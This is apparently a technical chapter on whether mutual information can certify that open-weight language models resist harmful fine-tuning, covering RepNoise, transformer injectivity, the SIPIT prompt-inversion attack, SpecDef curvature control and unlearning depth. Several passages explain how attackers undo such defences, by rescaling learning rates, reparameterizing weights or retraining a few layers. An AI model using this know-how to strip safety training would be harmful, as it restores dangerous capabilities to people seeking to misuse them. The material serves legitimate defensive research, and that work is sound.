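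*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the inputs are discrete and the non-linear functions are strictly increasing, as tanh is, then I(X;Z) equals H(X) for all weights except a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in that set. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is therefore ln 4096 ≈ 8.3 nats at every layer and every stage of training. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves converged on this value. They concluded that earlier studies had tracked clustering, in which the activations for inputs of the same class draw closer together.

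Goldfeld and colleagues got a useful value for I(X;Z) by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron. The noise makes I(X;Z) finite and roughly equal to the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. A classifier of handwritten digits made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 at 0.5. A defender could adopt this definition of information and say that harmful activations are indistinguishable in practice.

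One drawback of the definition is that the number of samples needed to estimate the information grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer, and the activation vectors in Llama-2-7b have 4,096 components. Even for one plot of a small network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

The measured information also depends on the scale of the activations. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same outputs but have different amounts of information once noise is added. In the example above, if we add noise of standard deviation 1 to Z = wX, the noisy Z contains more than 0.98 bits about X when w = 3 and less than 0.01 bits when w = 0.1. Without the noise, the two networks compute the same function if the next layer divides by w. A defender could therefore lower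 the measured information by scaling down one layer's weights and scaling up the next layer's, without changing the released model's behavior.

### Distinct prompts give distinct activations

The theorem that Goldfeld and colleagues used requires strictly monotone functions, and transformers contain other operations, such as attention and normalization, that can map different vectors to the same one. So there was some reason to expect language models to lose information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost never do. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, under these conditions:

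- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. ReLU fails this condition, but Nikolaou and colleagues report that the activation functions in current language models meet it.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with the whole dataset or with batches, and with step sizes between 0 and 1.

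Then, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore do so with probability one. A gradient step can't map a set of positive measure into a set of measure zero, so the activations still differ with probability one after training.

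If Z identifies the prompt X, then I(X;Z) = H(X) and I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), because X can be recovered from Z, along with all the information X carries about the answer Y. Under the theorem, then, a model can't reach I(Z;Y) = 0 on harmful text unless the prompts carry no information about the harmful answers.

The theorem doesn't quite apply to RepNoise. It covers plain gradient descent on the ordinary prediction loss, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained with the optimizer Adam and a loss that contains the noise term and a logarithm. It also concerns activations in the residual stream, but RepNoise acts on the outputs of the MLPs before they join that stream. Nor does the theorem rule out losing information through weights set by hand. If a developer gives two words the same embedding (the vector that represents a word at the input), prompts that differ only in those words become identical inside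 the model. But a defence that works by gradual training would have to reach such weights exactly, and the theorem makes that look very unlikely.

The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from text and code datasets and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. They found no collisions, which they defined as distances below one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every word in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. Again they found no collisions.

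The SIPIT algorithm recovers prompts from activations, given access to the weights and to the activations at every position in one layer. It starts with the first token, tries candidates until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. It also worked on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, so the result doesn't depend on very fine numerical detail. However, none of these models had gone through RepNoise, and a defended model might produce much more similar activations for different harmful prompts.

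*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) reconciles the invertibility of transformers on real text with the older intuition that they lose information. Several of a transformer's operations aren't invertible, so the whole model isn't invertible over arbitrary vectors, but it is invertible over the inputs that real text can produce.

The theorem also applies to an untrained transformer with random weights. Such a model has the highest possible I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), yet it can't answer a harmful question and takes a long time to learn how. Its Shannon mutual information is the same as a fully capable model's, so high mutual information can't be what makes relearning fast.

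### Matching Gaussian noise without losing information

RepNoise doesn't minimize I(X;Z) directly. The derivation uses the KL divergence between the activations for each prompt and standard Gaussian noise, averaged over prompts. Write p(z|x) for the distribution of activations given one prompt, p(z) for the distribution pooled over all prompts, and g for the Gaussian. Then

average KL(p(z|x) ‖ g) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ g)

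The logarithm of p(z|x)/g(z) is the sum of log p(z|x)/p(z) and log p(z)/g(z). The average of the first term is the mutual information I(X;Z), and the average of the second is the divergence of the pooled activations from the Gaussian g(z). Neither average can be negative, so a defender who drives their sum to zero also drives I(X;Z) to zero. The activations would then have the same Gaussian distribution for every prompt, so they would carry no information about the prompt.

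This can't happen in a deterministic network, because each prompt gives one fixed vector, and the KL divergence between a single point and a Gaussian is infinite. Rosati and colleagues give other reasons for abandoning the KL term, namely that they can't observe the true distribution of harmful activations and that KL divergence isn't a proper distance. They replaced it with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a fixed family of smooth functions. The kernel determines the family, and the kernel formula given with the training procedure computes the square of the MMD.

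MMD compares the pool of harmful activations with a pool of noise samples, ignoring which prompt produced which activation. If the network gave each prompt an activation picked at random from the pool on every pass, the activations would carry no information about the prompt, but the MMD would stay the same. The noise term therefore constrains the pooled distribution, p(z), but not the mutual information, I(X;Z).

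The noise term can reach its minimum without any information disappearing. For example, let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Z = Φ⁻¹(X), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This maps 0.159 to about −1, 0.5 to 0, and 0.975 to 1.96. Z then has the standard normal distribution, so its MMD from Gaussian noise is zero, but computing Φ(Z) recovers X. If the harmful answer is "yes" when X is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, even a linear classifier can read it from the sign of Z.

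The MMD does little to constrain the mutual information between X and Z. For example, let Z = ρ · Φ⁻¹(X) + √(1 − ρ²) · N, where N is standard Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Z is standard normal for every value of ρ, but the mutual information, −½ ln(1 − ρ²), can take any non-negative value.

| ρ | Average KL from the Gaussian (nats) | I(X;Z) (nats) | MMD from the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
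| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The KL term from the derivation would differ across these rows, whereas the term in the code is the same for all of them. The KL term equals the mutual information in each row because the pooled divergence is zero.

The noise term penalizes a network that does remove the information. Suppose a single activation is 0 for every harmful prompt, so that I(X;Z) = 0. With the kernel exp(−(u − v)²), its squared MMD from standard Gaussian noise is 1 + 1/√5 − 2/√3 ≈ 0.29, compared with 0 for the invertible example above. A deterministic network's only source of randomness is its input, so its activations can resemble Gaussian noise only if they vary with the prompt.

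In a large layer, a Gaussian target with unit variance has the opposite effect from the one a defender wants. Two independent standard Gaussian vectors with 4,096 components are typically about √(2 × 4096) ≈ 90 apart. A model that matched this target perfectly would therefore place the activations for different harmful prompts far apart, and an observer could tell the prompts apart even with considerable noise added. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the information remaining after noise is added falls when activations cluster, and this target discourages clustering.

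The noise term could still affect relearning. Pushing activations towards a Gaussian distribution could scramble the arrangement of information that later layers depend on, and an attacker might need many updates to restore it. Theorem 1 wouldn't account for this effect, because it is only about how much information the representations carry.

### Routes around the noised activations

Even if the noise term removed all the information from the activations it acts on, information from the prompt could still reach the output through the residual stream or the question tokens, both of which the training procedure leaves open.

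Rosati and colleagues chose the MLP outputs because, once the model has added them to the residual stream, each layer's activations closely resemble those of the layer before. They do so because the stream carries earlier content forward. For example, suppose the stream holds +3 or −3 depending on the prompt, and the MLP adds pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The MLP's output contains no information about the prompt, but the sum almost always has the same sign as the stream's original value, so the sign alone preserves more than 0.98 of the original bit.

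The question tokens matter even more, because the harmful answer depends mostly on the question. An attacker who wants to restore harmful answers can leave the noised activations unchanged and train the model to use the information that attention already brings in from the question tokens.

### Usable information

Shannon's measure counts anything that some decoder could extract, however complicated. A natural repair is to count only what a realistic decoder can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues defined such a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), and Rosati and colleagues use it in their 2026 paper, with logistic classifiers as the decoders. Choose a class V of allowed decoders, for instance all linear classifiers. The usable information in Z about Y is

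I_V(Z→Y) = (lowest loss in V without seeing Z) − (lowest loss in V given Z)

If V contains every possible decoder, the first loss is H(Y) and the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the result can be much lower.

Usable information fits RepNoise better than Shannon's measure does. Suppose that a defended model gave every harmful prompt its own vector, with no relation between the vectors of similar prompts. I(Z;Y) would not fall, because a decoder with a complete table of prompts and vectors could look up the answer. But a linear classifier trained on some of the prompts would do no better than chance on the rest. Usable information would therefore be close to zero, and a defender could reasonably say that the model had lost information. Usable information can also change gradually during training, while true mutual information stays constant.

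A drawback of usable information is that it doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so processing can increase it. In the earlier example, where Y is whether the prompt's two digits differ and Z keeps both digits, a linear classifier can't get a lower loss than guessing would. The usable information is therefore zero, even though I(Z;Y) is 1 bit. Suppose the next layer computes, from Z alone, a single number that is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. A linear classifier can read the answer from that number, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The layer created no Shannon information, but it made the existing information easy to read, which is most of what the layers of a network do.

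The argument for RepNoise depended on the data processing inequality in several places. With Shannon information, a low value at one layer limits every later layer and the output, and a low I(X;Z) limits I(Z;Y). With usable information, the value can be low at layer 10 and high at layer 11. This gives the defender a reason to apply the loss at every layer, as RepNoise does. It also means that low values at every layer only rule out recovering the information with decoders in V that read one layer at a time.

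The result also depends on V, the class of decoders considered. Enlarging V never lowers the value, and as V grows towards all possible decoders, the value approaches I(Z;Y), which for an injective model is all the information the prompt contains about the answer. If a defender chooses a small V, training can lower the value, but an attacker isn't limited to V, because fine-tuning can change both Z and the layers that read it.

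## Models with no harmful information that relearn in one step

Under the strictest standard, I(Z;Y) = 0, the activations Z contain no information about the harmful answer Y. A defender who met this standard wouldn't have to argue about which decoders are realistic, because no decoder could find anything. Gradual training almost certainly can't get a real transformer to exactly zero, but much simpler models can reach it. In their 2026 paper on tamper resistance, Rosati and colleagues construct several such models, one of which relearns its task in a single update.

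### What a certificate has to guarantee

The paper asks whether mutual information can serve as a certificate, meaning a lower bound on relearning time that a defender computes from the released model. Let γ(θ) be some statistic of the released weights θ, and let B turn its value into a number of updates. B is a certificate if

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A)

for every model in a stated class and every attack A in a stated family, where τ is the relearning time.

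The defender chooses which attacks a certificate covers. A certificate for a single attack applies only to that attack, and one for a family of attacks must hold for the fastest attack in it. Rosati and colleagues count only training updates, so any changes an attacker makes to the weights before training are not counted unless the certificate explicitly includes them. The defender can also exclude attacks that damage the model's ordinary abilities too much.

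Suppose γ measures only mutual information. Two models with the same mutual information then get the same bound, however much they differ in other ways. If one needs 500 updates to relearn and the other needs 3, the bound for both can be at most 3. One model that relearns quickly is therefore enough to defeat this kind of certificate for every model with the same mutual information.

### The same function with different relearning times

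Reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing its function, so it can produce many models with equal information. Let X be −1 or +1 with equal probability, let the harmful answer be Y = X, and let the model compute Z = abX, where a and b are trainable weights. The squared loss is ½(ab − 1)². The three models below all compute 0.1X and start at a loss of 0.405. The last column gives the number of gradient descent updates, at a step size of 0.1, needed to bring the loss below 0.1.

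| a | b | Output at release | I(Z;Y) | Relearning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.1X | 1 bit | 13 updates |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1X | 1 bit | 6 updates |
| 0.032 | 3.16 | 0.1X | 1 bit | 1 update |

No test of the models' outputs could distinguish them, but their parameter Jacobians differ. The derivative of the output with respect to a is bX, and with respect to b it is aX, so the first update changes the product ab by about 0.09 × (a² + b²). That is 0.018 in the top row and 0.9 in the bottom row, where the required increase in ab is exactly 0.9.

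Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that, for a linear reparameterization, running gradient descent on the changed weights is equivalent to keeping the original weights and changing the step sizes. Dividing a by 10 and multiplying b by 10, which turns the top row into the bottom row, has the same effect as staying in the top row and using a step size 100 times larger for a and 100 times smaller for b. The equivalence holds at every update of plain gradient descent, but other optimizers need a separate analysis.

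A certificate that depends only on information therefore can't exceed the shortest relearning time among all reparameterized versions of a model. In the example, the shortest time is one update, although the version in the top row takes 13.

The effect also occurs in transformers. Rosati and colleagues made six versions of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, that all gave the same outputs. They trained each version to memorize the same 128 random associations, using the same batches in the same order. Depending on the version, the loss took between 865 and 1,825 updates to fall to 1. They ran each version once and tested only memorization, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

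This argument leaves open the case where a defender removes all the harmful information. Every version of the model with I(Z;Y) = 0 might be slow to relearn, in which case the limit would be high and the certificate could still be useful. To rule this out, Rosati and colleagues needed a model that has no harmful information but relearns quickly.

### Zero information and one update

Their example has a single weight, a. X is again −1 or +1 with equal probability and Y = X, but now Z = aX. The defender releases the model with a = 0.

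1. At release, Z is 0 for both inputs. It is independent of Y, so I(Z;Y) = 0.
2. The attacker's loss is ½(aX − Y)². Since Y = X and X² = 1, this equals ½(a − 1)² for every example, so it starts at 0.5.
3. The gradient is a − 1, which is −1 at release.
4. One update with a step size of 1 changes a from 0 to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1.
5. The model now computes Z = X, and its loss is zero.

The relearning time is one update for every loss threshold below 0.5. No certificate that covers this model and this attack can therefore guarantee that relearning takes more than one update when the representations contain no harmful information, so such a certificate is useless.

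The attack takes only one step because its step size of 1 is ideal for this loss. With a step size of 0.01, bringing the loss down to 0.005 takes 230 updates. A certificate that excluded large steps could therefore give a higher bound for this model, but only because of that restriction, and the defender would need a reason to expect attackers to take only small steps.

Exact zeros are rare in practice, but one update of size 1 gives a = 1 from any starting value. If the defender's training stops at a = 0.001, for example, I(Z;Y) is a full bit, as in the earlier example of Z = wX, and the model still relearns in one step.

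A model with a = 0 does nothing useful, so Rosati and colleagues add a separate weight for a harmless task and train that weight only on safe data. The attack changes only a, so the model can do the harmless task both before and after the attack. Because the harmful data played no part in training this model, its weights contain no information about that particular dataset, yet it relearns the harmful task in one update. The amount of such information in the weights matters to developers who filter their training data.

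The example works because the input already makes the task easy. X is the answer, so the model only has to pass it to the output. Harmful tasks for a language model are much harder, and the example doesn't suggest that a model would relearn them in one update. It shows that whatever makes them take longer isn't the absence of information in the activations, because here the activations contain none and relearning still takes one update.

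### Removing a layer's information without changing its derivatives

The one-weight model belongs to a larger family in which the defender can remove all the information and leave the Jacobian exactly as it was. Let φ(x) be a fixed list of features computed from the input, for example by the frozen lower part of a pretrained network. Let the representation be

Z = Wφ(x) + c

where W is a matrix of trainable weights and c is a trainable vector. A defender who wants Z to carry no information can train it towards some constant u by minimizing the average of ½‖Z − u‖². The choice W = 0, c = u brings this loss to zero. Z is then the same for every input, so I(Z;Y) = 0.

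The derivatives of Z don't depend on W or c. With two features and one output, for instance,

Z = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + c

and the derivatives with respect to w₁, w₂ and c are φ₁, φ₂ and 1. If an input has features 2 and −1, the derivatives are 2, −1 and 1 before the removal, and they are still 2, −1 and 1 after it. A given small change to the weights therefore moves the output exactly as far as it would have done in the original model.

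The tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, also stays the same. J is the Jacobian over all the attacker's examples, and K describes how an update on one example changes the outputs on the others. Gradient descent is fast when K moves the outputs strongly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, with a squared loss, if every eigenvalue of K is at least 1 and a step size of 0.1 is stable, 44 updates are enough to cut the loss to a hundredth of its starting value. This calculation uses the kernel and the loss, but not I(Z;Y).

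The linear case is evidence only about removing information from a single representation. It empties one layer and may leave the harmful information in φ(x), and an attacker who can still use good features ought to relearn quickly. RepNoise is meant to remove information at every layer, so its defenders could fairly object to the comparison. That objection doesn't apply to the one-weight model, whose only layer has no information. In a deeper network, the effect on the Jacobian depends on which weights the removal changes, as a two-layer example in the paper demonstrates.

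### The same information with different relearning times

Developers can also try to keep harmful data from influencing the weights. The relevant quantity is then the mutual information between the harmful training data and the trained weights, rather than I(Z;Y). Rosati and colleagues use a model that sees the same examples in different orders to show that this quantity doesn't determine relearning time either.

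The model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ for its only input. One training example is harmful, with a label Y that is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The others are safe and have the label 0. The loss is ½(θ − label)², and training starts from θ = 0. Safe examples before the harmful one have no effect because θ is already 0. The harmful example moves θ to ηY, where η is the step size. Each later safe example multiplies θ by 1 − η.

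θ never quite reaches zero, however many safe examples follow, and its sign still gives the harmful label, so the weight always has 1 bit of information about the harmful example. But the size of θ depends on the order of the examples, and it determines the loss at which an attacker starts.

The table is for ten training examples and η = 0.5. The attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss is at most 0.1.

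| Position of the harmful example | Size of the weight at release | Information about the harmful label | Starting loss | Relearning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 2 updates |
| 9th | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.281 | 5 updates |
| 8th | 0.125 | 1 bit | 0.383 | 7 updates |
| 1st | 0.001 | 1 bit | 0.499 | 8 updates |
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 updates |

Relearning takes four times as long in the fourth row as in the first, even though the information is the same. In the last two rows, a model that saw the harmful example first and a model that never saw it take equally long to relearn, although one has the full bit of information and the other has none.

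Every row has the same curvature, and each update multiplies the loss by 0.81. The difference in delay comes entirely from the starting loss, which can't rise above 0.5, so adding more safe examples would soon stop increasing the delay. The constant 1 bit depends on storing θ exactly. Rounding the weight to two decimal places would remove the bit from only the fourth row.

Rosati and colleagues tested whether training order matters in a language model by training Pythia-160M on ordinary web text and inserting a fixed block of news classification at different points. Relearning the classification task took less time when the block came later, with a sharp drop near the end of training. The effect was smaller for a second task, writing text from structured data. These results support the idea that order changes relearning time. But they didn't measure the information in the weights in either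 experiment, so the claim that information stays constant comes from the one-weight model.

### Fourteen releases with identical outputs

The linear construction is simple enough to build on top of a real language model. Rosati and colleagues froze Pythia-160M and used it to turn news articles from the AG News dataset into activation vectors, h. They then added a small trainable head to sort the articles into four topics. This harmless task stands in for a capability that a developer wants to remove.

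The head computes

Z = A(sBh)

where B and A are matrices and s is a fixed number, the scale. A final classifier reads the topic from Z. The experiment went as follows.

1. They trained the head and the classifier once on the topic labels.
2. They set A to zero. Z was then zero for every article, so I(Z;Y) was exactly 0.
3. They made 14 releases with different values of s, from 1 down to 0. Since Z was zero in all of them, their outputs were identical to the last bit.
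4. They retrained only A, for 500 updates with a learning rate (the step size) of 0.1. They repeated this five times per release, with the examples in a different order each time.
5. They recorded the first check at which accuracy on separate validation articles reached 70%. The checks came after the first update and then every five updates.

| Scale s | Median relearning time | Final test accuracy | Equivalent learning rate at s = 1 |
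|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 update | 85% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 6 updates | 84% | 0.00625 |
| 0.0625 | 31 updates | 80% | 0.00039 |
| 0.02 | 306 updates | 83% | 0.00004 |
| 0.015 | more than 500 | 66% | 0.0000225 |
| 0 | more than 500 | 26% | 0 |

All of these releases have zero harmful information, but their relearning times range from one update to more than 500, the experiment's limit. At scales of 0.015 and below, none of the five runs reached 70% accuracy within that limit.

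The delay in the lower rows is only a change of learning rate, so it does not show a successful defence. The model's output depends on A only through the product Ã = sA. The gradient with respect to A is s times the gradient with respect to Ã, so an update changes A by an amount proportional to s. The resulting change in Ã is s times the change in A, which makes it proportional to s². An attack at scale s with learning rate 0.1 therefore follows exactly the same path as an attack at scale 1 with learning rate 0.1 × s².

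Retraining the release with s = 0.02 is thus the same as retraining the fast release with a learning rate 2,500 times lower. An attacker can cancel the difference by tuning the learning rate, as anyone who trains models normally does. The small scale slows an attack that uses a fixed learning rate, but it provides no intrinsic barrier to relearning.

The measured relearning times fit this explanation closely. If relearning time is proportional to 1/s², the median of 136 updates at a scale of 0.03 implies a median of 306 at 0.02, which is exactly the measured value. It also implies about 544 at 0.015, so the runs at that scale probably failed only because they stopped at 500 updates, when their accuracy had reached 66%.

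The release with s = 0 has zero gradient with respect to A, so no learning rate makes the attack work. But the experiment limits the attacker to gradient descent on A. Rosati and colleagues present this case as a control, not as a defence against someone who can change the weights in other ways.

The experiment compares models with identical information at Z, and the single update at s = 1 doesn't estimate how fast a typical "unlearned" model recovers. The researchers trained B and the classifier on the same topics before removing A, so most of what the head needed was still in place. A developer who wanted to delete a capability would presumably remove those parts too.

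### What the result leaves open

One counterexample refutes a guarantee meant to hold for every model, but it doesn't show that most models behave the same way. Rosati and colleagues reject mutual information alone as a certificate of slow relearning. They don't claim that models trained with RepNoise relearn quickly, and those models could still relearn slowly for other reasons.

A defender could also try to prove a bound for a narrower class that excludes the one-weight model, such as large transformers that have gone through one particular training procedure. The proof would have to use some feature of those transformers that limits how fast they learn, so the bound would come from that feature rather than from removing information. Nobody has identified such a feature yet, and the experiments don't reveal one, since even in a small BERT model whose relearning slowed after removal, changing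 the weights without changing the outputs made relearning fast again.

Rosati and colleagues mention Fisher information as a possible starting point for a better measure. It measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly, so it is much closer to the Jacobian than to mutual information. In the coin-like tasks above, it would distinguish the fast and slow versions of a model, which mutual information can't. But it describes the model only very close to the released weights, and fine-tuning moves away from them. Whether a local measure like this can support a guarantee about a whole attack is an open question.

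Another open question is whether relearning can still be fast when the attacker uses an optimizer such as natural gradient descent, which in its ideal form follows the same path through the space of functions however the model is parameterized. The three two-weight models in the first table would then relearn at the same speed, so the argument from reparameterization would no longer apply. The one-weight example suggests that relearning can still be fast, since its speed doesn't depend on finding a special version of the model.

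### Controlling the curvature of the loss

If information at release doesn't control the speed of relearning, a defender can try to control the speed directly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which appeared in February, look for properties of the loss that determine how many updates gradient descent needs. They consider three:

- The defender could put the model in a bad local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is high but every small change makes it higher. Such points seem to be rare in deep networks and are very hard to find, and the noise in ordinary training can carry a model out of them.
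- The defender could move the weights far from any that perform the harmful task. Pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods that try to increase the distance have worked poorly.
- The defender could make the loss more sharply curved, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

They choose curvature, and the two-weight loss L = ½(100u² + v²) from the discussion of gradient size shows why it might work. The steep direction kept the step size small, so v took 69 updates to halve. If the defender replaces 100 with 1,000,000, the attacker has to use a step size of about 0.000001, and v takes about 693,000 updates to halve.

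Limited numerical precision also makes relearning harder, because computers lose weight updates that are too small. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models don't learn at all with learning rates below about one millionth. If a defender makes training unstable at every learning rate large enough to have an effect, an attacker has no usable learning rate.

The Hessian, which describes this curvature, is far too large to compute for a language model. The paper instead proves a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The bound depends on the largest singular values of the model's weight matrices. For example, in a three-layer network, the second derivatives that involve the first and third layers contain the second layer's weight matrix as a factor. Increasing that matrix's largest singular values raises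 the curvature, provided the directions it stretches line up well enough with those of the neighbouring factors.

SpecDef is itself a reparameterization that multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large number, α, and adds layers that undo the effect on the output. The two-weight model in the first table behaves similarly when a = 0.01 and b = 10. It still computes 0.1X, but at a step size of 0.1 its first update overshoots so far that the loss grows without limit.

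This makes SpecDef almost the reverse of RepNoise. It removes no information. The released model gives the same harmful answers as before, and the mutual information between its output and those answers doesn't change. Any resistance it provides comes entirely from the geometry of the loss. A developer who also wants the model to refuse harmful requests has to train it to do so separately.

Rosati and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with BeaverTails, a dataset that includes harmful answers. The undefended model reached their harmfulness threshold after 293 updates at the lowest of five learning rates and after 40 at the highest. With α at one million, training broke down in every run at all five rates, and the final harmfulness scores were below 0.05. They define a breakdown as at least a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and count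 it as a success for the defender because the attacker is left with a damaged model. In a separate test before any attack, scores on benchmarks of ordinary abilities changed by no more than one point, even with α at one billion.

A major drawback of SpecDef is that it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. It changes the curvature for all data, so it fails the trainability criterion that Rosati and colleagues set out in their earlier work on immunization. Reducing α is risky because gradients grow along with the curvature, and a moderate value can make relearning faster with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Judging by its title, the group's follow-up, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), seems to describe a more selective version aimed at particular data.

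The classical results that the paper builds on give only an upper bound on the number of updates needed to reach a low loss. Raising the curvature raises this bound, but an attacker may need far fewer updates. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection to defences that rely on the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest. The two-weight loss above has a condition number of 100, but if the released model starts with v = 0, a single update with a step size of 0.01 reaches the minimum.

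That paper's alternative combines high curvature with a plateau, a region around the released weights where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of updates, and this bound is higher when the condition number is large and the gradients during those updates are small. The method, BECON, therefore increases the condition number while training the model so that one small step along the harmful gradient barely lowers the harmful loss.

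This seems to conflict with the February paper, which warns that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work because it allows larger learning rates. The Pythia-160M experiment supports this warning. Reducing s made the gradients small but reduced the curvature even more, so an attacker could compensate by raising the learning rate. BECON's steep directions are supposed to prevent that. The combination is more plausible than either part alone, but the theorem assumes that the loss is a single bowl, curved upwards in every direction, which isn't true of a language model's loss.

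Attackers can also reparameterize a model whose curvature has been controlled, so a certificate that covers them must hold for the fastest-learning version they can reach. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of these defences, including SpecDef, using resources that grow only linearly with model size. They recommend curvature control for preventing accidental loss of safety training.

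## Why noise in the late layers alone is said to fail

In their 2024 paper, Rosati and colleagues give a second explanation of why RepNoise works, which doesn't depend on Theorem 1. They attribute the method's resistance to its "depth", meaning how thoroughly it removes information about harmful text from all the layers, not just the last few. On this view, harmful fine-tuning soon undoes a defence that acts only on the late layers.

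### The argument for depth

Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Suppose a defender turns only the activations at layer 31 into noise. Layers 0 to 30 still compute everything they did before, including most of what the model needs to write a harmful answer. An attacker only has to retrain layer 31 to turn their output into words again.

Retraining a small part of a model on top of good features can be very fast. In the Pythia-160M experiment described earlier, Rosati and colleagues emptied a small head that sat on an intact model, and the fastest version returned to 70% accuracy after one update. The attacker doesn't need to know which layers contain the noise, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights together.

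This is a good reason to expect shallow defences to fail. Deep ones might fail too, because an attacker might be able to repair many layers about as quickly as one.

### Why not empty only the first layer?

In a strict chain of layers, the data processing inequality seems to make it easy to remove information at every depth, because anything removed from layer 0 would also be missing from the other 31 layers. RepNoise still applies its noise and ascent terms at every layer, and the only reason given in the paper is that this reduces I(X;Z) as much as possible.

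One answer is that a transformer isn't a strict chain, because the residual stream carries information past the noised MLP outputs.

Removing all information from layer 0 would also damage the model. The defender wants to remove information only from the representations of harmful text, so layer 0 would have to treat harmful and harmless text differently. In the 2024 paper, linear probes trained to tell the two apart did very poorly in the early layers.

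Most importantly, the data processing inequality holds for fixed weights, but an attacker changes them. Suppose the defender emptied layer 0 of information and left the weights of layers 1 to 31 unchanged. Every layer would then contain zero information, but the attacker would only need to repair layer 0 for the whole network to work as before. This is the argument against late-layer noise, applied to the first layer instead. If changing many layers helps, it must be because the attacker then has more to repair, which the amount of information in the activations doesn't measure.

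The paper has some evidence that acting on every layer matters. When Rosati and colleagues removed the layer-by-layer version of the ascent term, harmfulness scores after six attacks rose from 0.08–0.13 to 0.38–0.69. The noise term presumably still acted on every layer in that test. If so, noise at all depths was not enough to protect the model.

### Weight changes at each layer

Rosati and colleagues tested how deep their defence goes by comparing RepNoise with "adversarial loss", a version that has the retention loss and gradient ascent but no noise term. This version was much weaker, scoring 0.70 for harmfulness after an attack with 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest of three learning rates, compared with 0.12 for RepNoise.

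In a layer-by-layer comparison with the weights of a Llama-2-7b-chat fine-tuned on harmful text, the weights of the model defended with adversarial loss differed most in the last layers. With RepNoise, the differences were spread more evenly over the network.

This pattern fits the depth argument but is weak evidence for it. Each distance is measured from an attacked model, so it combines the defence's changes with the attack's. If both increased a weight by 1, the distance for that weight would be zero even though the defence had changed it. The size of a change is also a poor measure of its effect, since reparameterization can alter weights greatly without altering what the model computes. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain what the weight changes mean.

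### Reading harmful text from each layer

They next applied the model's output head to the activations at every layer, a method often called the logit lens. For 100 randomly chosen harmful and harmless texts, they recorded the average log-probability that the head gave to each text. Adversarial loss lowered the log-probability of harmful text mostly near the last layer, while RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly across the layers. They describe the second pattern as deep information removal.

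Using this readout to judge RepNoise is a problem because the ascent term trains the model to do badly on it at every layer. An even fall in log-probability across layers therefore shows only that training achieved its objective.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, show how misleading this readout can be. Their method, the Unlearning Depth Score, uses three models: one that learned a set of facts, one that never saw them, and one that learned them and then went through unlearning.

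1. Run the unlearned model on a question and save its activations at one layer.
2. Copy them into the model that knows the facts, and let that model's remaining layers finish the computation.
3. Measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops.
4. Divide this by the drop caused by activations from the model that never saw the facts. A result of 0 means that the fact is intact at that layer, and 1 means that it is gone.

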